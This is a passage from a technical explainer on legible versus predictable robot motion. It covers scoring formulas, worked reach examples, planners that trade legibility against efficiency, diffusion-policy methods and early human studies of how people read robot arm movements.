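| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.50 | 0.95 |
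| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The observer is as sure of the goal a quarter of a second into the bulging reach as she is at the end of the straight one. Averaging her confidence over time with the weight T − t gives a legibility of 0.65 for the straight reach and 0.84 for the bulging one.

The straight reach has a constant velocity of (1, 4), so its cost is ½(1 + 16) = 8.5. The bulging reach has a sideways velocity of 5 − 8t, whose square averages 6.33, so its cost is ½(6.33 + 16) = 11.17. The predictability scores are exp(−8.5), about 0.0002, and exp(−11.17), about 0.00001. The bulging reach is more legible and less predictable, as we would expect from the definitions in an ambiguous scene.

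The last row of the table looks wrong because the observer is only 88% sure of the right bottle even though the hand has reached it. In the bulging reach, she was more sure earlier, while the hand was still out to the side. This happens because the cost-to-go formula gives the hand a full second to finish the reach from any position. If the hand instead has only the remaining 1 − t seconds, the cost-to-go is ½|G − q|² / (1 − t) and the log-odds become 2x / (1 − t), which grow without limit as the hand arrives. The legibility scores then rise to 0.73 and 0.88, and their order stays the same.

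The simple formula can be badly wrong when there are more bottles. With a third bottle at (3, 4), a hand that reaches the right bottle at (1, 4) has made 8.5 units of progress towards that bottle but 10.5 towards the third, because squared distances shrink fastest when they are large. The modelled observer then assigns a probability of 12% to the bottle in the robot's grip and 87% to the third bottle. The version with the remaining time avoids this error.

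### The weight on early moments

By definition, legible motion lets the observer infer the goal quickly, and the weight f is the only part of the score that accounts for speed. If f is constant, the score is a plain average, 0.72 for the straight reach and 0.89 for the bulging one, and it no longer depends on whether the observer is sure early or late.

Two more reaches show the difference. Both bulge to the right by the same amount and have a cost of 10.9. The first, x = t + 6t(1 − t)², bulges early, and the second, x = t + 6t²(1 − t), bulges late.

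| Weight f(t) | Early bulge | Late bulge |
|---|---|---|
| T − t | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Constant | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| t | 0.89 | 0.91 |

With a weight that grows over time, the late bulge scores higher. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* gives f(t) = t as an example of a weight that emphasises the early steps, but this weight emphasises the late ones.

The theory gives no reason to prefer T − t over other weights that fall over time. Pagliarani and colleagues allow any weight that decreases and never becomes negative. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* uses exp(−αt), where a designer can choose a larger α to make the weight fall faster. When a planner searches for the most legible motion, the weight also changes the motion's shape by making the robot exaggerate earlier or later. The right weight depends on what the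 observer has to do. If she must choose her own bottle within half a second, anything that becomes clear later doesn't help her, so a weight that drops to zero at half a second would suit her better than one that falls gradually.

### Dependence on units

The most predictable reach possible has an awkwardly low predictability of 0.0002 because exp(−C) equals 1 only when C is zero, and under the squared-speed cost C is zero only if the robot does not move. The score also depends on the unit of length. The next table gives the scores for the same two reaches with the scene measured in metres, in the original units of 10 centimetres, and in centimetres.

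| Unit | Cost, straight / bulging | Predictability, straight / bulging | Legibility, straight / bulging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 0.085 / 0.112 | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.502 / 0.505 |
| 10 centimetres | 8.5 / 11.17 | 0.0002 / 0.00001 | 0.65 / 0.84 |
| 1 centimetre | 850 / 1,117 | about 10⁻³⁶⁹ / 10⁻⁴⁸⁵ | 0.993 / 0.999 |

The predictability scores in the bottom row are so small that a computer's standard number format rounds them to zero. The legibility scores also change, because the goal posterior depends on C. The modelled observer learns almost nothing from either reach when lengths are in metres, but when they are in centimetres she knows the goal almost as soon as the hand moves, even on the straight path, so the scene no longer seems ambiguous.

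Changing the unit of length can change the scores, even though it cannot change what a real person infers. This happens because Dragan absorbs λ, the number that expresses how strictly the observer expects efficient motion, into the cost C, so the choice of unit sets λ. One way to fix this is to put λ back in front of C and fit it to people's guesses. Without that step, the order of two predictability scores is meaningful, but the size of the gap between them is not, and neither is the absolute value of a legibility score.

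The same caution applies to published values. For two reaches by HERB, a mobile robot with two arms, Dragan and Srinivasa report predictability scores of 0.54 and 0.42 and legibility scores of 0.63 and 0.67. If the predictability scores are plain values of exp(−C), the costs were about 0.62 and 0.87, and the scale is far coarser than in the bottle example. That scale determines how large a legibility gain of 0.04 is.

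The raw predictability score, exp(−C), also falls with distance. For a direct one-second reach, doubling the distance to the bottle raises C from 8.5 to 34, although an observer would expect the reach just as much. Dividing the score by its value for the best trajectory to the same goal removes this effect. Every straight reach then scores 1, and the bulging reach in the example scores 0.07.

Pagliarani and colleagues instead measure predictability as the average log-likelihood per step, (1/N) log p(ξ | G\*), where N is the number of steps in the trajectory. The logarithm avoids extremely small numbers, and dividing by N keeps long motions from scoring badly just because they are long. The probability p need not come from a cost function. They suggest fitting it to motions that people have demonstrated, and adjusting it using cases where people stepped in to correct the robot. But averaging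 over many steps can hide a single bad one. They note that one unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials, and recommend also reporting rare and extreme behaviour.

### Dependence on timing

The legibility score averages over time, so a robot can raise it by spending more time where its position is informative. Suppose the hand follows the bulging path but stops for one second at its widest point. C is based on squared speed, so standing still adds nothing to it and C remains 11.17. Legibility rises from 0.84 to 0.90, even though the observer learns nothing during the pause and gets her bottle a second later.

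When the duration is fixed, this trick raises the cost because the hand has to move faster on the rest of the path. If the hand covers the straight path in half a second and then waits at the bottle, legibility rises from 0.65 to 0.74, but the cost doubles from 8.5 to 17. Some of the rise in legibility is deserved, because the observer does learn the goal sooner. But the score cannot distinguish a robot that informs her earlier from one that lingers after she already knows the goal.

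If C is the length of the path, the robot can hurry to an informative position and stop there without adding to C, even when the duration is fixed. Using path length also changes the observer's inference, because the cost-to-go is then the plain distance to each bottle. After a quarter of a second, the observer assigns the right bottle a probability of 54% on the straight path and 65% on the bulging one, instead of 62% and 88%. A legibility score therefore means little unless its author also states the cost function, the duration and the weight.

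### What one average hides

Two motions with the same legibility score can be very different to work beside. One might keep the observer 75% sure of the true goal throughout. The other might make her practically certain in the first quarter, return her to 50% for the middle half, and make her practically certain again in the last quarter. With the weight T − t, the first and last quarters together count for half the score, so the second motion also scores 0.75. But someone who has to decide which bottle to take halfway through the second motion would be guessing.

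Dragan and Srinivasa found this problem in *Generating Legible Motion*, where the score came from people's answers. People watched a video of a moving dot and stopped it when they felt confident about the dot's goal. The score combined how early they stopped the video with whether they were right. For the most exaggerated motion, the average score did not fall significantly, but people had either guessed at the beginning or waited until the end. The average did not show that the middle of the motion had become unclear. Plotting the goal posterior over time, or reporting its lowest value after the first moments, would show this.

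### Comparing different scenes

Legibility scores from different scenes can't be usefully compared. With equal priors, the observer initially gives each bottle a probability of 50% if there are two bottles and 10% if there are ten, so the average begins from a different level. Scale also affects the scores. Halving the size of the bottle scene while keeping the shapes of the two reaches lowers their scores from 0.65 and 0.84 to 0.54 and 0.62. Dragan and Srinivasa explain that when the goals are near, the robot could still switch to the other one with little extra effort, so the same shape of motion is weaker evidence of its goal.

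The highest attainable score also differs between scenes. If three bottles stand side by side and the robot reaches for the middle one, any exaggeration points towards one of its neighbours. The most legible reach is then the straight one, which is also the most predictable. With bottles at (−1, 4), (0, 4) and (1, 4) and the simple cost-to-go of the worked example, no reach for the middle bottle can score more than 0.33. A low score here reflects the difficulty of the scene and is not evidence of a poor planner.

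A fairer comparison is the gain over the predictable motion in the same scene, which is 0.19 in the worked example. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness* ranks all the trajectories in its dataset that lead to the same goal and spreads the ranks evenly from −1 to 1, labelling −1 maximally ambiguous, 0 maximally predictable and 1 maximally legible. Ranking removes the effect of the scene's scale, but it also removes how much two trajectories differ. The label for 0 is also doubtful, because the trajectory in the middle of a ranking by legibility is the most efficient one only if the dataset contains about as many curves that bend towards the wrong goal as bend away from it.

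### Measures without a cost function

Computing the goal posterior requires a cost function that describes the observer, and the cost-to-go from every point to every goal. Researchers who train robots on recorded demonstrations often have neither, so they use simpler measures.

The commonest one in work with diffusion models comes from Bronars, Cheng and Xu, in *Legibility Diffuser*. It adds up the hand's distance from the other goal at each step and divides each distance by the step number t, so that early distances count most:

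D(ξ) = Σ |G′ − ξ(t)| / t

*Encoding Predictability and Legibility* calls this the detachment score and describes it as a proxy for legibility when the two goals are close together. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness* uses a version with squared distances and finds it less sensitive to subtle differences in legibility.

The detachment score leaves out the observer's probabilities, the cost of the motion, the starting point and even the position of the true goal. In the bottle example, with steps a quarter of a second apart, it is 5.67 for the straight reach and 6.60 for the bulging one, which agrees with the legibility score. But a hand that stays at its starting point for three steps and jumps to the right bottle on the fourth scores 8.06, because staying still keeps it far from the left bottle. The observer remains at 50% until the jump. The score is therefore a reasonable guide only for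 comparing motions that advance towards the goal at about the same rate.

Bronars and colleagues use it to compare methods that imitate such demonstrations, which limits the danger. They rescale the scores so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values among the training demonstrations. On a simulated reach for one of two blocks, their method averaged 1.14 and an ordinary diffusion model 0.77. On a real arm, the scores were 0.68 and 0.42. These scores show that their robot kept further from the wrong block. Bronars and colleagues leave it to a future user study to test whether people read the robot's intention sooner.

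Distance is of little use for kitchen tasks in which the robot moves several objects, so Bronars and colleagues score the time of contact instead. Two task goals share all their objects but one. The robot scores higher the sooner it touches the object unique to the true goal, and it scores zero if it first touches the object unique to the other goal. This measure ignores everything the hand does before contact, including a reach that makes the choice obvious.

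*Controlling Intent Expressiveness* simplifies the goal posterior. It assumes that the hand's position has a bell-shaped distribution around the goal it is heading for, with the same spread σ for every goal. The probability of each goal then depends only on the hand's current distances from the goals, not on where the hand started. With σ = 1, this gives exactly the same probabilities as the worked example. But if the hand starts closer to one bottle, the observer in this model favours that bottle before the hand has moved, while Dragan and Srinivasa's observer compares progress and begins undecided.

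The score built on this posterior adds up −log P(G\*) over the motion, giving early steps more weight. Lower totals mean clearer motion. The logarithm partly solves the problem of the unclear middle. With T − t as the weight, the steady motion at 75% averages 0.29 and the one that drops to 50% halfway averages 0.35, so the two no longer tie. Moments when the observer favours the wrong goal count even more heavily.

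### Scoring a single action

The legibility score needs a whole trajectory, which is a problem for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, work on such arms for people with motor impairments. The robot guesses which object the user wants and helps to move towards it, and legible motion can show her what it has guessed. It cannot plan a complete path in advance because it does not know what she will do next. Liu and colleagues therefore score each action a, taken in the current state q:

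L(a) = log π(a | q, G\*) − log max π(a | q, G)

Here G\* is the goal the robot has inferred, and the maximum is taken over all the other goals. The term π(a | q, G) is the probability that a user who wanted G would choose this action. It grows exponentially with how much closer the action brings the hand to G, minus a penalty for effort. A positive L means the action fits the inferred goal better than any other goal, a value near zero means it fits the inferred goal and another about equally well, and a negative value means it fits another goal better.

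Suppose the hand's first step in the bottle scene has length 1, and each unit of distance gained counts for one unit in the exponent. A step straight towards the right bottle brings the hand 1 unit closer to it and 0.85 closer to the left one, so L is 0.15. A step directly to the right gives L = 0.47, about three times as much, but brings the hand only 0.12 closer to the right bottle. To keep the robot from wandering sideways, Liu and colleagues add a term for closeness to the goal and consider only actions within a cone around the direct line.

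With two goals, L is the amount that one action adds, by Bayes' rule, to the log-odds that an observer reasoning with the same π assigns to the robot's goal. L ignores earlier actions, so it gives the same score to an action that raises an undecided observer from 50% to 62% and one that raises an observer from 98.2% to 98.9% (L = 0.5 in both cases). It also doesn't give early moments extra weight, and the closest rival can be an object that the earlier motion has already ruled out. These simplifications let the robot compute L at every step.

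### How the formulas compare

Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, tested ten formulas, taken from six papers, on the same motions. They designed eight reaches for a robot arm by hand, so that no formula would score motions it had produced. They stopped the videos at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reach and asked 640 people to guess which of three objects the arm was reaching for. The share of correct guesses measured the legibility of each partial reach independently of the formulas.

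Most of the formulas had a rank correlation with people's guesses of about 0.5 in absolute value. Several had the wrong sign because they subtract a penalty for long trajectories, and people guess better the longer they watch. The best formula that did not use people's answers, by Bodden and colleagues, measures how directly the hand is moving towards the true goal and ignores the other possible goals. This result is weaker evidence against the goal posterior than it seems, because in data that mix short and long snippets, any quantity that improves as the hand nears its goal will correlate with correct guesses.

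In a second test, 102 people watched the first half of two simulated reaches from one of three camera angles. Dragan and Srinivasa's score correlated negatively with their guesses, because it was higher for the straighter reach, which people did not find more legible. But a formula that ignores the camera angle gives only two values in this test, so the sign of its correlation depends on a single comparison. Wallkotter and colleagues also used every formula as published, without fitting its settings to the scene, which is a real disadvantage for a score whose values depend on the unit of length.

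## Trading legibility against efficiency

The two scores can rank existing trajectories, but to produce a legible reach, a planner has to search for one. In an ambiguous scene, making the motion more legible makes it less efficient, so the planner also needs a rule for how much efficiency to give up.

### Climbing the legibility score

Dragan and Srinivasa search by gradient ascent. The planner stores a trajectory as a list of waypoints and starts from the most predictable one, which in the bottle example is the straight reach. It computes the gradient of the legibility score, which is the direction in which small shifts of the waypoints raise the score fastest. It moves the waypoints a little way in that direction, computes the gradient again for the new trajectory, and repeats. In symbols, each trajectory ξᵢ leads to the next one by

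ξᵢ₊₁ = ξᵢ + (1/η) M⁻¹ ∇Legibility(ξᵢ)

Here ∇Legibility is the gradient and 1/η sets the step size. The factor M⁻¹ keeps the path smooth. Without it, each waypoint would move independently of its neighbours, and the path could become jagged. Dragan and Srinivasa choose M to be the Hessian of C, the matrix of its second derivatives. With the squared-speed cost, a push on one waypoint then shifts the whole path, by an amount that decreases linearly from that waypoint to zero at the start and the goal.

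In the bottle example, where the reach takes one second, the gradient at time t is

2(1 − t) × p(1 − p) × (G\* − G′)

where p is the probability that the observer gives the right bottle at that moment. The first factor is the weight on early moments. The second is largest when she is undecided and shrinks as she becomes sure. The third is an arrow from the left bottle to the right one, so every waypoint moves to the right and none moves forwards or backwards. Along the straight reach, the push is 0.71 a quarter of the way through, 0.39 at the halfway point and 0.15 at three quarters.

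With a step size of 10, the first update moves the path right by 4.8 centimetres at a quarter of a second, 5.2 at half a second and 3.1 at three quarters. Legibility rises from 0.65 to 0.79 and the cost from 8.5 to 9.3. The path bends outward early because the early pushes are the strongest. A symmetrical bulge with the same cost would have a legibility of 0.78.

Exaggeration is one of the twelve classic principles of animation, but Dragan and Srinivasa point out that they never programmed the robot with a definition of exaggeration or a reason to use it. The exaggerated motion resulted from maximising the probability of the right goal.

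### Why the search needs a restraint

If the planner keeps following the same gradient, each update can increase legibility by moving the path further right. The product p(1 − p) is zero only when p is 0 or 1, and with two goals and the squared-speed cost, the observer's probability never reaches either value while the hand is at a finite distance. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude, to their surprise, that a planner that optimises legibility alone can become arbitrarily unpredictable.

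The gains shrink quickly, though. The table uses reaches x = t + 4b·t(1 − t), where b is the width of the bulge in units of 10 centimetres. Setting b = 0 gives the straight reach of the worked example, and b = 1 gives the bulging one. The cost is 8.5 + 8b²/3.

| Bulge b | Cost | Legibility | Legibility gained per unit of extra cost, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 0.65 | |
| 0.5 | 9.17 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
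| 1 | 11.17 | 0.84 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 19.17 | 0.91 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 51.17 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The first 5 centimetres of bulge add 8% to the cost and close a third of the gap between the straight reach's score and a perfect score of 1. In the lower rows of the table, doubling the bulge roughly halves the remaining gap and quadruples the cost added by the detour. By then, the remaining gap comes almost entirely from the first moments of the reach, when the hand has hardly left its starting point and the observer cannot yet learn anything from its path. A wider bulge shortens those moments but cannot remove them.

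These figures also assume that the observer considers only a fixed list of goals. A real person may start to consider others when a hand swings 40 centimetres wide of a bottle that is 40 centimetres away. It therefore makes sense to stop the planner early, because further gains in legibility require a large loss of efficiency and, beyond some point, exist only in the model.

### A penalty or a limit

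Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa's first paper of 2013 restrains the search with a penalty. The planner maximises

legibility(ξ) − λC(ξ)

The λ in this formula sets how heavily the designer penalizes inefficiency. It is unrelated to the λ that described how strictly the observer expects efficient motion. The penalty keeps detours from growing without limit, because legibility can never exceed 1. The straight reach scores 0.65, so a detour can add at most 0.35. If λ times the detour's cost is more than that, the overall score is lower than for the straight reach.

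*Generating Legible Motion*, which Dragan and Srinivasa published later the same year, replaces the penalty with the trust region. The planner maximises legibility among trajectories that satisfy C(ξ) ≤ β. Dragan and Srinivasa impose this limit because the observer model has no support outside the region. They do not claim that trajectories with higher C sacrifice too much efficiency for legibility. They propose to find β by experiment, as the point beyond which the motion stops getting easier for people to read.

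In the calculation, however, the limit turns into a penalty. While the cost is below β, the planner makes the ordinary update. Once an update would cross the limit, the planner approximates C near the current trajectory by a linear function and looks for the best step that keeps the approximate cost at β. The standard method for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, gives

ξᵢ₊₁ = ξᵢ + (1/η) M⁻¹ (∇Legibility − λ∇C)

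The bracket is the gradient of legibility − λC, the quantity the penalty method maximises. Here the planner solves for λ at every step instead of the designer choosing it. The resulting update is the ordinary legibility step, minus the part that would change the cost, plus a small correction that returns the cost to β if error in the linear approximation has moved it away. The trajectory moves along the boundary of the trust region until no step along it increases legibility.

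When the search converges, λ is the amount of legibility that one more unit of cost would add. With a limit of β = 11.17, the best reach in the table has b = 1, where λ is 0.021. A planner that used a penalty with λ = 0.021 and no limit would choose the same reach, so the choice between the two methods matters little in any one scene.

A penalty and a limit differ when the scene changes. Suppose the bottles are 40 centimetres apart instead of 20, which makes the straight reach much clearer. With the penalty still at 0.021, the best bulge shrinks from 10 centimetres to about 6, because a detour now adds less legibility. Under a limit that allows the same detour as before, the hand still swings just as wide. With two goals, the legibility gradient never reaches zero, so the planner uses all of the allowed detour, however little legibility it gains.

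A fixed β is also stricter for longer reaches. The limit of 11.17 allows a 10-centimetre bulge on the reach in the example, but it rules out even a straight reach to a bottle twice as far away, which has a cost of 34. A designer can avoid this by limiting the extra cost, C(ξ) − V_G\*(S), instead of the total.

Both kinds of restraint remain in use. Goyal and colleagues use another form of the penalty for their robot in a hallway, minimising a weighted sum of a functional cost and a legibility cost. The functional cost covers safety, efficiency and obstacle avoidance. The legibility cost is the probability of the true intent with a minus sign. Because a pedestrian may change course, their controller replans a short distance ahead at each time step. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (2024) uses the other kind of restraint, an "inconvenience budget"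 that keeps the robot heading for its goal and stops it from doing more than its share of the work of avoiding a collision. A separate "markup factor" in the robot's cost function rewards acting early, so the robot turns aside sooner when someone approaches. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) found in several standard test domains that planning in discrete steps also needs a restraint.

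### What sets the price of legibility

The efficiency lost for a given gain in legibility depends mainly on the scene. In the bottle example, the gap between the goals has the largest effect. If the bottles are 40 centimetres apart, the straight reach scores 0.85, slightly more than the 10-centimetre bulge scores when they are 20 centimetres apart. If they are only 10 centimetres apart, the straight reach scores 0.54. Raising that to 0.77 takes a bulge of 17 centimetres and an extra cost of 7.6. With a gap of 20 centimetres, the same score takes a bulge of 5 centimetres and an extra cost of 0.67, less than a tenth as much. Dragan and Srinivasa show the same effect in two scenes. After 1,000 iterations of the optimiser, the path bends much further when the goals are close together.

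With the simple cost-to-go, the observer's odds depend only on the gap between the bottles and on how far the hand has moved sideways, so halving every distance in the scene increases the loss of efficiency exactly as much as halving the gap alone. The hand would then have to swing out 17 centimetres on a reach only 20 centimetres deep. This is awkward for robots that work at close quarters, such as on a crowded tabletop, because under this model they need the widest movements but have the least room for them.

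When three bottles stand in a row and the robot reaches for the middle one, a longer path cannot make the motion more legible, because the straight reach is already the most legible one. The sideways gradient is zero there, so an optimiser that starts from the straight reach never leaves it, whatever the values of λ and β. The robot would have to signal its goal by some means other than the shape of its path. The usual trade-off applies to the bottles at the two ends, because the hand can always move further away from the other two.

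When there are obstacles, C also includes a penalty for coming close to them. Dragan and Srinivasa take this penalty from CHOMP, an established motion planner, and place an obstacle near the path. The predictable trajectory passes the obstacle at a comfortable distance. Over up to 100,000 iterations, the legibility optimiser pushes the path much closer to the obstacle than the observer would expect, because this moves it away from the other goal.

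When a single cost C combines clearance and path length, an optimiser that is working correctly can give up some of either to gain legibility. Limiting total C does not prevent this, because a short path close to the obstacle can have the same C as a longer, safer one. Goyal and colleagues' functional cost also adds safety and efficiency together, so the same exchange is possible there in principle. If a minimum clearance matters, the designer should impose it as a separate rule that gains in legibility cannot override.

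### Where the climb can stop too soon

Gradient ascent climbs to a nearby peak of the legibility score, which may not be the highest one. Dragan and Srinivasa warn that the score is not concave, so it can have several peaks. When C includes obstacles, they often see different starting trajectories lead to different results. A path that begins on one side of a vase tends to stay there, even if the other side would be clearer. They add that local peaks are also possible with a quadratic cost, and that starting from the most predictable trajectory does not guarantee avoiding them.

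A penalty can trap an optimiser in a local optimum even with two bottles and no obstacles. Suppose the robot has taken the left bottle so often that the observer starts with odds of about 400 to 1 that it will do so again, but today it wants the right one. A small bulge in the path adds to the penalty and hardly changes her mind. With λ = 0.01, among the reaches x = t + 4b·t(1 − t), legibility minus the extra penalty peaks at about 0.006 with a bulge of 2 centimetres and falls below zero at 10 centimetres. It then climbs to more than 0.11 at 35 to 40 centimetres, where the bulge is wide enough to overcome her expectation. An optimiser that starts from the straight reach stops at 2 centimetres and misses the better solution. A simple remedy is to run the search from several starting trajectories and keep the best result.

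*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* uses a different search method. Its planner, DUBIOUS, handles several observers who each see only part of the area, and a waypoint counts for an observer only if she can see it. The score jumps at the edge of each observer's view, so it has no usable gradient there. DUBIOUS therefore uses STOMP, which tries random variations of the current trajectory and shifts it towards the ones that score well. STOMP also starts from the straight line, but it is less likely to get stuck because a random variation can land beyond lower-scoring trajectories that a gradient step would never cross.

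For real arms, a further difficulty is that the gradient requires the cost-to-go from every waypoint to every candidate goal. When the cost is squared speed in the space of joint angles, the cost-to-go has a formula, and Dragan and Srinivasa could optimise the motion of a seven-joint arm in real time. The hand's path after 10, 20 and 40 iterations looks much like the bulging paths in the plane. With obstacles there is usually no formula, and the planner must approximate. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a crude approximation may be good enough, because legibility depends on how the goals are ranked, and an approximation that leaves out whole components of C could give very wrong costs and still rank the goals correctly.

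### Letting the robot choose how much

When a planner uses a fixed λ or β, the designer must decide in advance how much legibility the robot should aim for. Recent work with diffusion models tries to make that choice adjustable. These models learn from recorded demonstrations and need no cost function. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers in place of the robot's next actions. A neural network estimates the noise in them, given the robot's state and goal, and the policy removes that noise over a series of steps until a usable motion remains.

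*Legibility Diffuser*, by Bronars and colleagues, is the forerunner of this work. At each step it asks the network for three noise estimates, one for the true goal, one for the opposing goal and one for no goal at all. It combines them as

ε = (1 + w) ε(G\*) − αw ε(G′) − (1 − α)w ε(no goal)

The guidance weight w sets the strength of the effect, and α sets how much of it pushes away from the opposing goal. When the robot would move the same way whichever goal it had, all three estimates agree and the formula returns that estimate unchanged. When the estimates differ, the formula enlarges the difference. The result resembles the gradient method's exaggeration, but it comes from comparing what demonstrators did for each goal.

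This method also needs a limit, because high values of w drive the robot into situations unlike any in its demonstrations, from which it often cannot recover. Bronars and colleagues therefore shrink w as the motion proceeds. On the simulated task of reaching for one of two blocks, w starts at 7.5 and halves after each batch of actions, so the robot exaggerates its motion at the beginning, when clarity matters most, and finishes normally. It reached the right block every time in simulation and in 97% of trials on a real arm, the same rates as an ordinary diffusion policy. Without the decay, success fell as w rose.

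The demonstrations also limit how legible the motion can be. In the simulated kitchen, a robot scores higher the sooner it touches the object unique to its goal. The demonstrators always went through the objects in the same order. When the unique object came first in that order, Legibility Diffuser scored 0.86 and the ordinary policy 0.67. When it came sixth of seven, they scored 0.26 and 0.22. A robot that went straight to the object would have scored 0.73 in that case, but no demonstrator had done this, so the robot had no example to imitate.

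Legibility Diffuser always aims for the most legible motion it can produce, even when no one needs it. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (October 2025) makes the level of legibility adjustable. Its system, the Legibility Modulator, takes as input a rank from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible), the same rank used to label its training motions. These motions are smooth curves from the start to the goal. To spread them evenly, the designers divided the workspace into cells and collected curves whose widest point fell in different cells. One diffusion model turns the chosen rank into a rough path of eight points, and a second model turns that path into actions.

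With the dial at 1, the Modulator matches Legibility Diffuser. The table gives the distance-based score for reaches to each of two blocks. A higher score means the reach stays further from the wrong block.

| Method | Flat scene, red / green block | Simulated arm, red / green block |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 1.54 / 1.23 | 3.05 / 3.24 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 1.97 / 1.67 | 3.85 / 3.95 |
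| Legibility Modulator | 1.96 / 1.65 | 3.88 / 3.95 |

The new result is that the motions change smoothly and the score based on the goal posterior improves steadily as the dial turns from −1 to 1. In the tests at the legible end, the robot reached its block every time. A designer could thus choose a partly exaggerated reach, or an ambiguous one if the robot were playing a game. But the setting only ranks motions by legibility, so 0.5 does not correspond to any particular level of observer confidence. Someone also still has to choose the setting.

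In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (March 2026), the robot itself chooses between legible and efficient motion. The paper's method, SCDP, first trains an ordinary diffusion policy on 200 demonstrations and freezes it. It then trains two small add-on networks, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. Before the robot moves, a test checks whether the scene is ambiguous. If it is, the legibility network steers the motion. Otherwise, the efficiency network does.

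In principle, a scene is ambiguous if, along the efficient path, the true goal's probability exceeds some rival's by less than a threshold. The definition does not say when to compare them. At the start, an undecided observer gives all goals the same probability, so every scene would count as ambiguous. In practice, SCDP draws an ellipse that stretches from the robot towards and past the true goal, and calls the scene ambiguous if a rival lies inside it. This takes almost no computing time, but because the test is yes-or-no, moving a bottle by a centimetre can switch the robot from a direct reach to an exaggerated one. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* describes a more gradual version in earlier work by Bastarache and colleagues on robots that pass pedestrians, which gives more weight to legibility in ambiguous situations and to efficiency elsewhere.

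The next table shows SCDP's results for a simulated arm reaching for a block. Each cell gives the detachment score, which measures distance from the wrong block, and then efficiency, which is higher for shorter paths. Both scores are scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values in the training data.

| Method | Ambiguous scenes | Unambiguous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 0.52 / 0.67 | 0.43 / 0.65 |
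| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 / 0.13 | 0.67 / 0.31 |
| SCDP | 0.70 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.80 |

In ambiguous scenes, SCDP gains 0.18 in detachment over the ordinary policy and loses 0.24 in efficiency. Legibility Diffuser gains another 0.19 in detachment over SCDP but loses another 0.30 in efficiency. The trade-off worsens faster for a wheeled robot heading for one of two goals in a room. There, SCDP gains 0.22 in detachment and loses 0.30 in efficiency, and Legibility Diffuser gains another 0.21 and loses another 0.45. These scales differ from those in the bottle example, but the returns diminish in the same way. The test for ambiguity helps in unambiguous scenes, where SCDP has the shortest paths of the three methods.

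SCDP's designers also combine the two measures into a single score. On the block task, SCDP scores 0.58 in ambiguous scenes, against 0.61 for Legibility Diffuser, and 0.74 in unambiguous ones, against 0.43. The comparison favours SCDP by construction, because the combined score gives detachment more weight when the goals are close and efficiency more weight when they are far apart. SCDP is built to make the same switch, and Legibility Diffuser is not. SCDP's designers also had to rebuild Legibility Diffuser from its published description because the original code was not available. On a real arm, SCDP took about five seconds to generate a motion, no longer than the policy underneath it, but a person clearing a table might well pick up a bottle in that time.

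No one has yet tested any of the three diffusion methods with human observers. A rise in detachment from 0.52 to 0.70 could make an observer certain half a second sooner, or it could only add distance after she has already decided. Such tests are needed to tell whether the less efficient motions help observers, and whether the ellipse picks out the scenes in which people are actually unsure.

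## The first experiments: do people's judgements follow the scores?

The legibility score is based on a model of an observer, and real people may judge motions differently. Dragan and colleagues tested whether they do in the 2013 paper that introduced the definitions, and Dragan and Srinivasa tested the planner and its trust region later that year. In both studies people watched videos online, so participants never had to act on their guesses.

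### Two reaches and three characters

The first study tested the hypothesis that, for at least one task, people would find one trajectory more predictable and another more legible. Dragan and Srinivasa, who give the longest account of the study, chose the task of reaching for one of two objects standing close together, because they expected the two properties to differ most in an ambiguous scene. Three characters performed the reach: a dot on a screen (the "point robot"), the two-armed robot HERB, and a human.

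Each character had two reaches, both designed by hand. One scored higher on the predictability formula and the other on the legibility formula. The goal was always the object on the right, and the more legible reach curved out to the right.

They also tried to remove everything else that might give the goal away. HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements were the same in both videos, and its wrist turned faster at the start of the reach than at the end, as a human wrist does. They cropped out the human's head so that viewers could not follow the person's gaze. They also slowed the videos down so that differences in reaction times would matter less.

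The 432 participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. All were in the United States and had approval rates above 95% on earlier tasks. The study included a control question, such as what colour the dot had been, to identify people who were not paying attention. Different people took part in the predictability and legibility halves of the study.

In the predictability half, participants saw the character in its starting position and imagined how it would reach the goal. They drew the path they imagined, which made them commit to an expectation before the video could influence it. They then watched the video, rated from 1 to 7 how well the motion matched their expectation, and drew the path they had seen. Each person rated both reaches, in an order that varied between people. They saw only one character, because watching a dot might change what someone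 expects of a robot.

In the legibility half, each person watched one video, stopped it when they recognised the goal, and named the goal. They saw only one because the goal never changed, so anyone who had watched a full reach would have known the answer for the next video. Dragan credits the method to Gielniak and Thomaz, who had used it to study robot motion that helps people anticipate what comes next.

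### What people expected

People rated the predictable reach as closer to their expectations by 0.8 points on the seven-point scale, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (F(1, 310) = 21.88, p < .001). Dragan and Srinivasa report an effect size of η² = .02, which would mean the choice of reach explains 2% of the variation in the ratings. But their F-value implies about 6%. The same calculation reproduces the effect sizes they report for two other tests, so the .02 is probably a slip. Even at 6%, people's ratings of the same video differed more than the average ratings of the two videos did.

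The average also hides large differences between the characters (F(2, 310) = 10.24, p < .001). For the dot, the predictable reach matched expectations clearly better than the legible one (p < .001 after correction for multiple comparisons). For HERB, the legible reach matched expectations as well as the predictable one, or slightly better.

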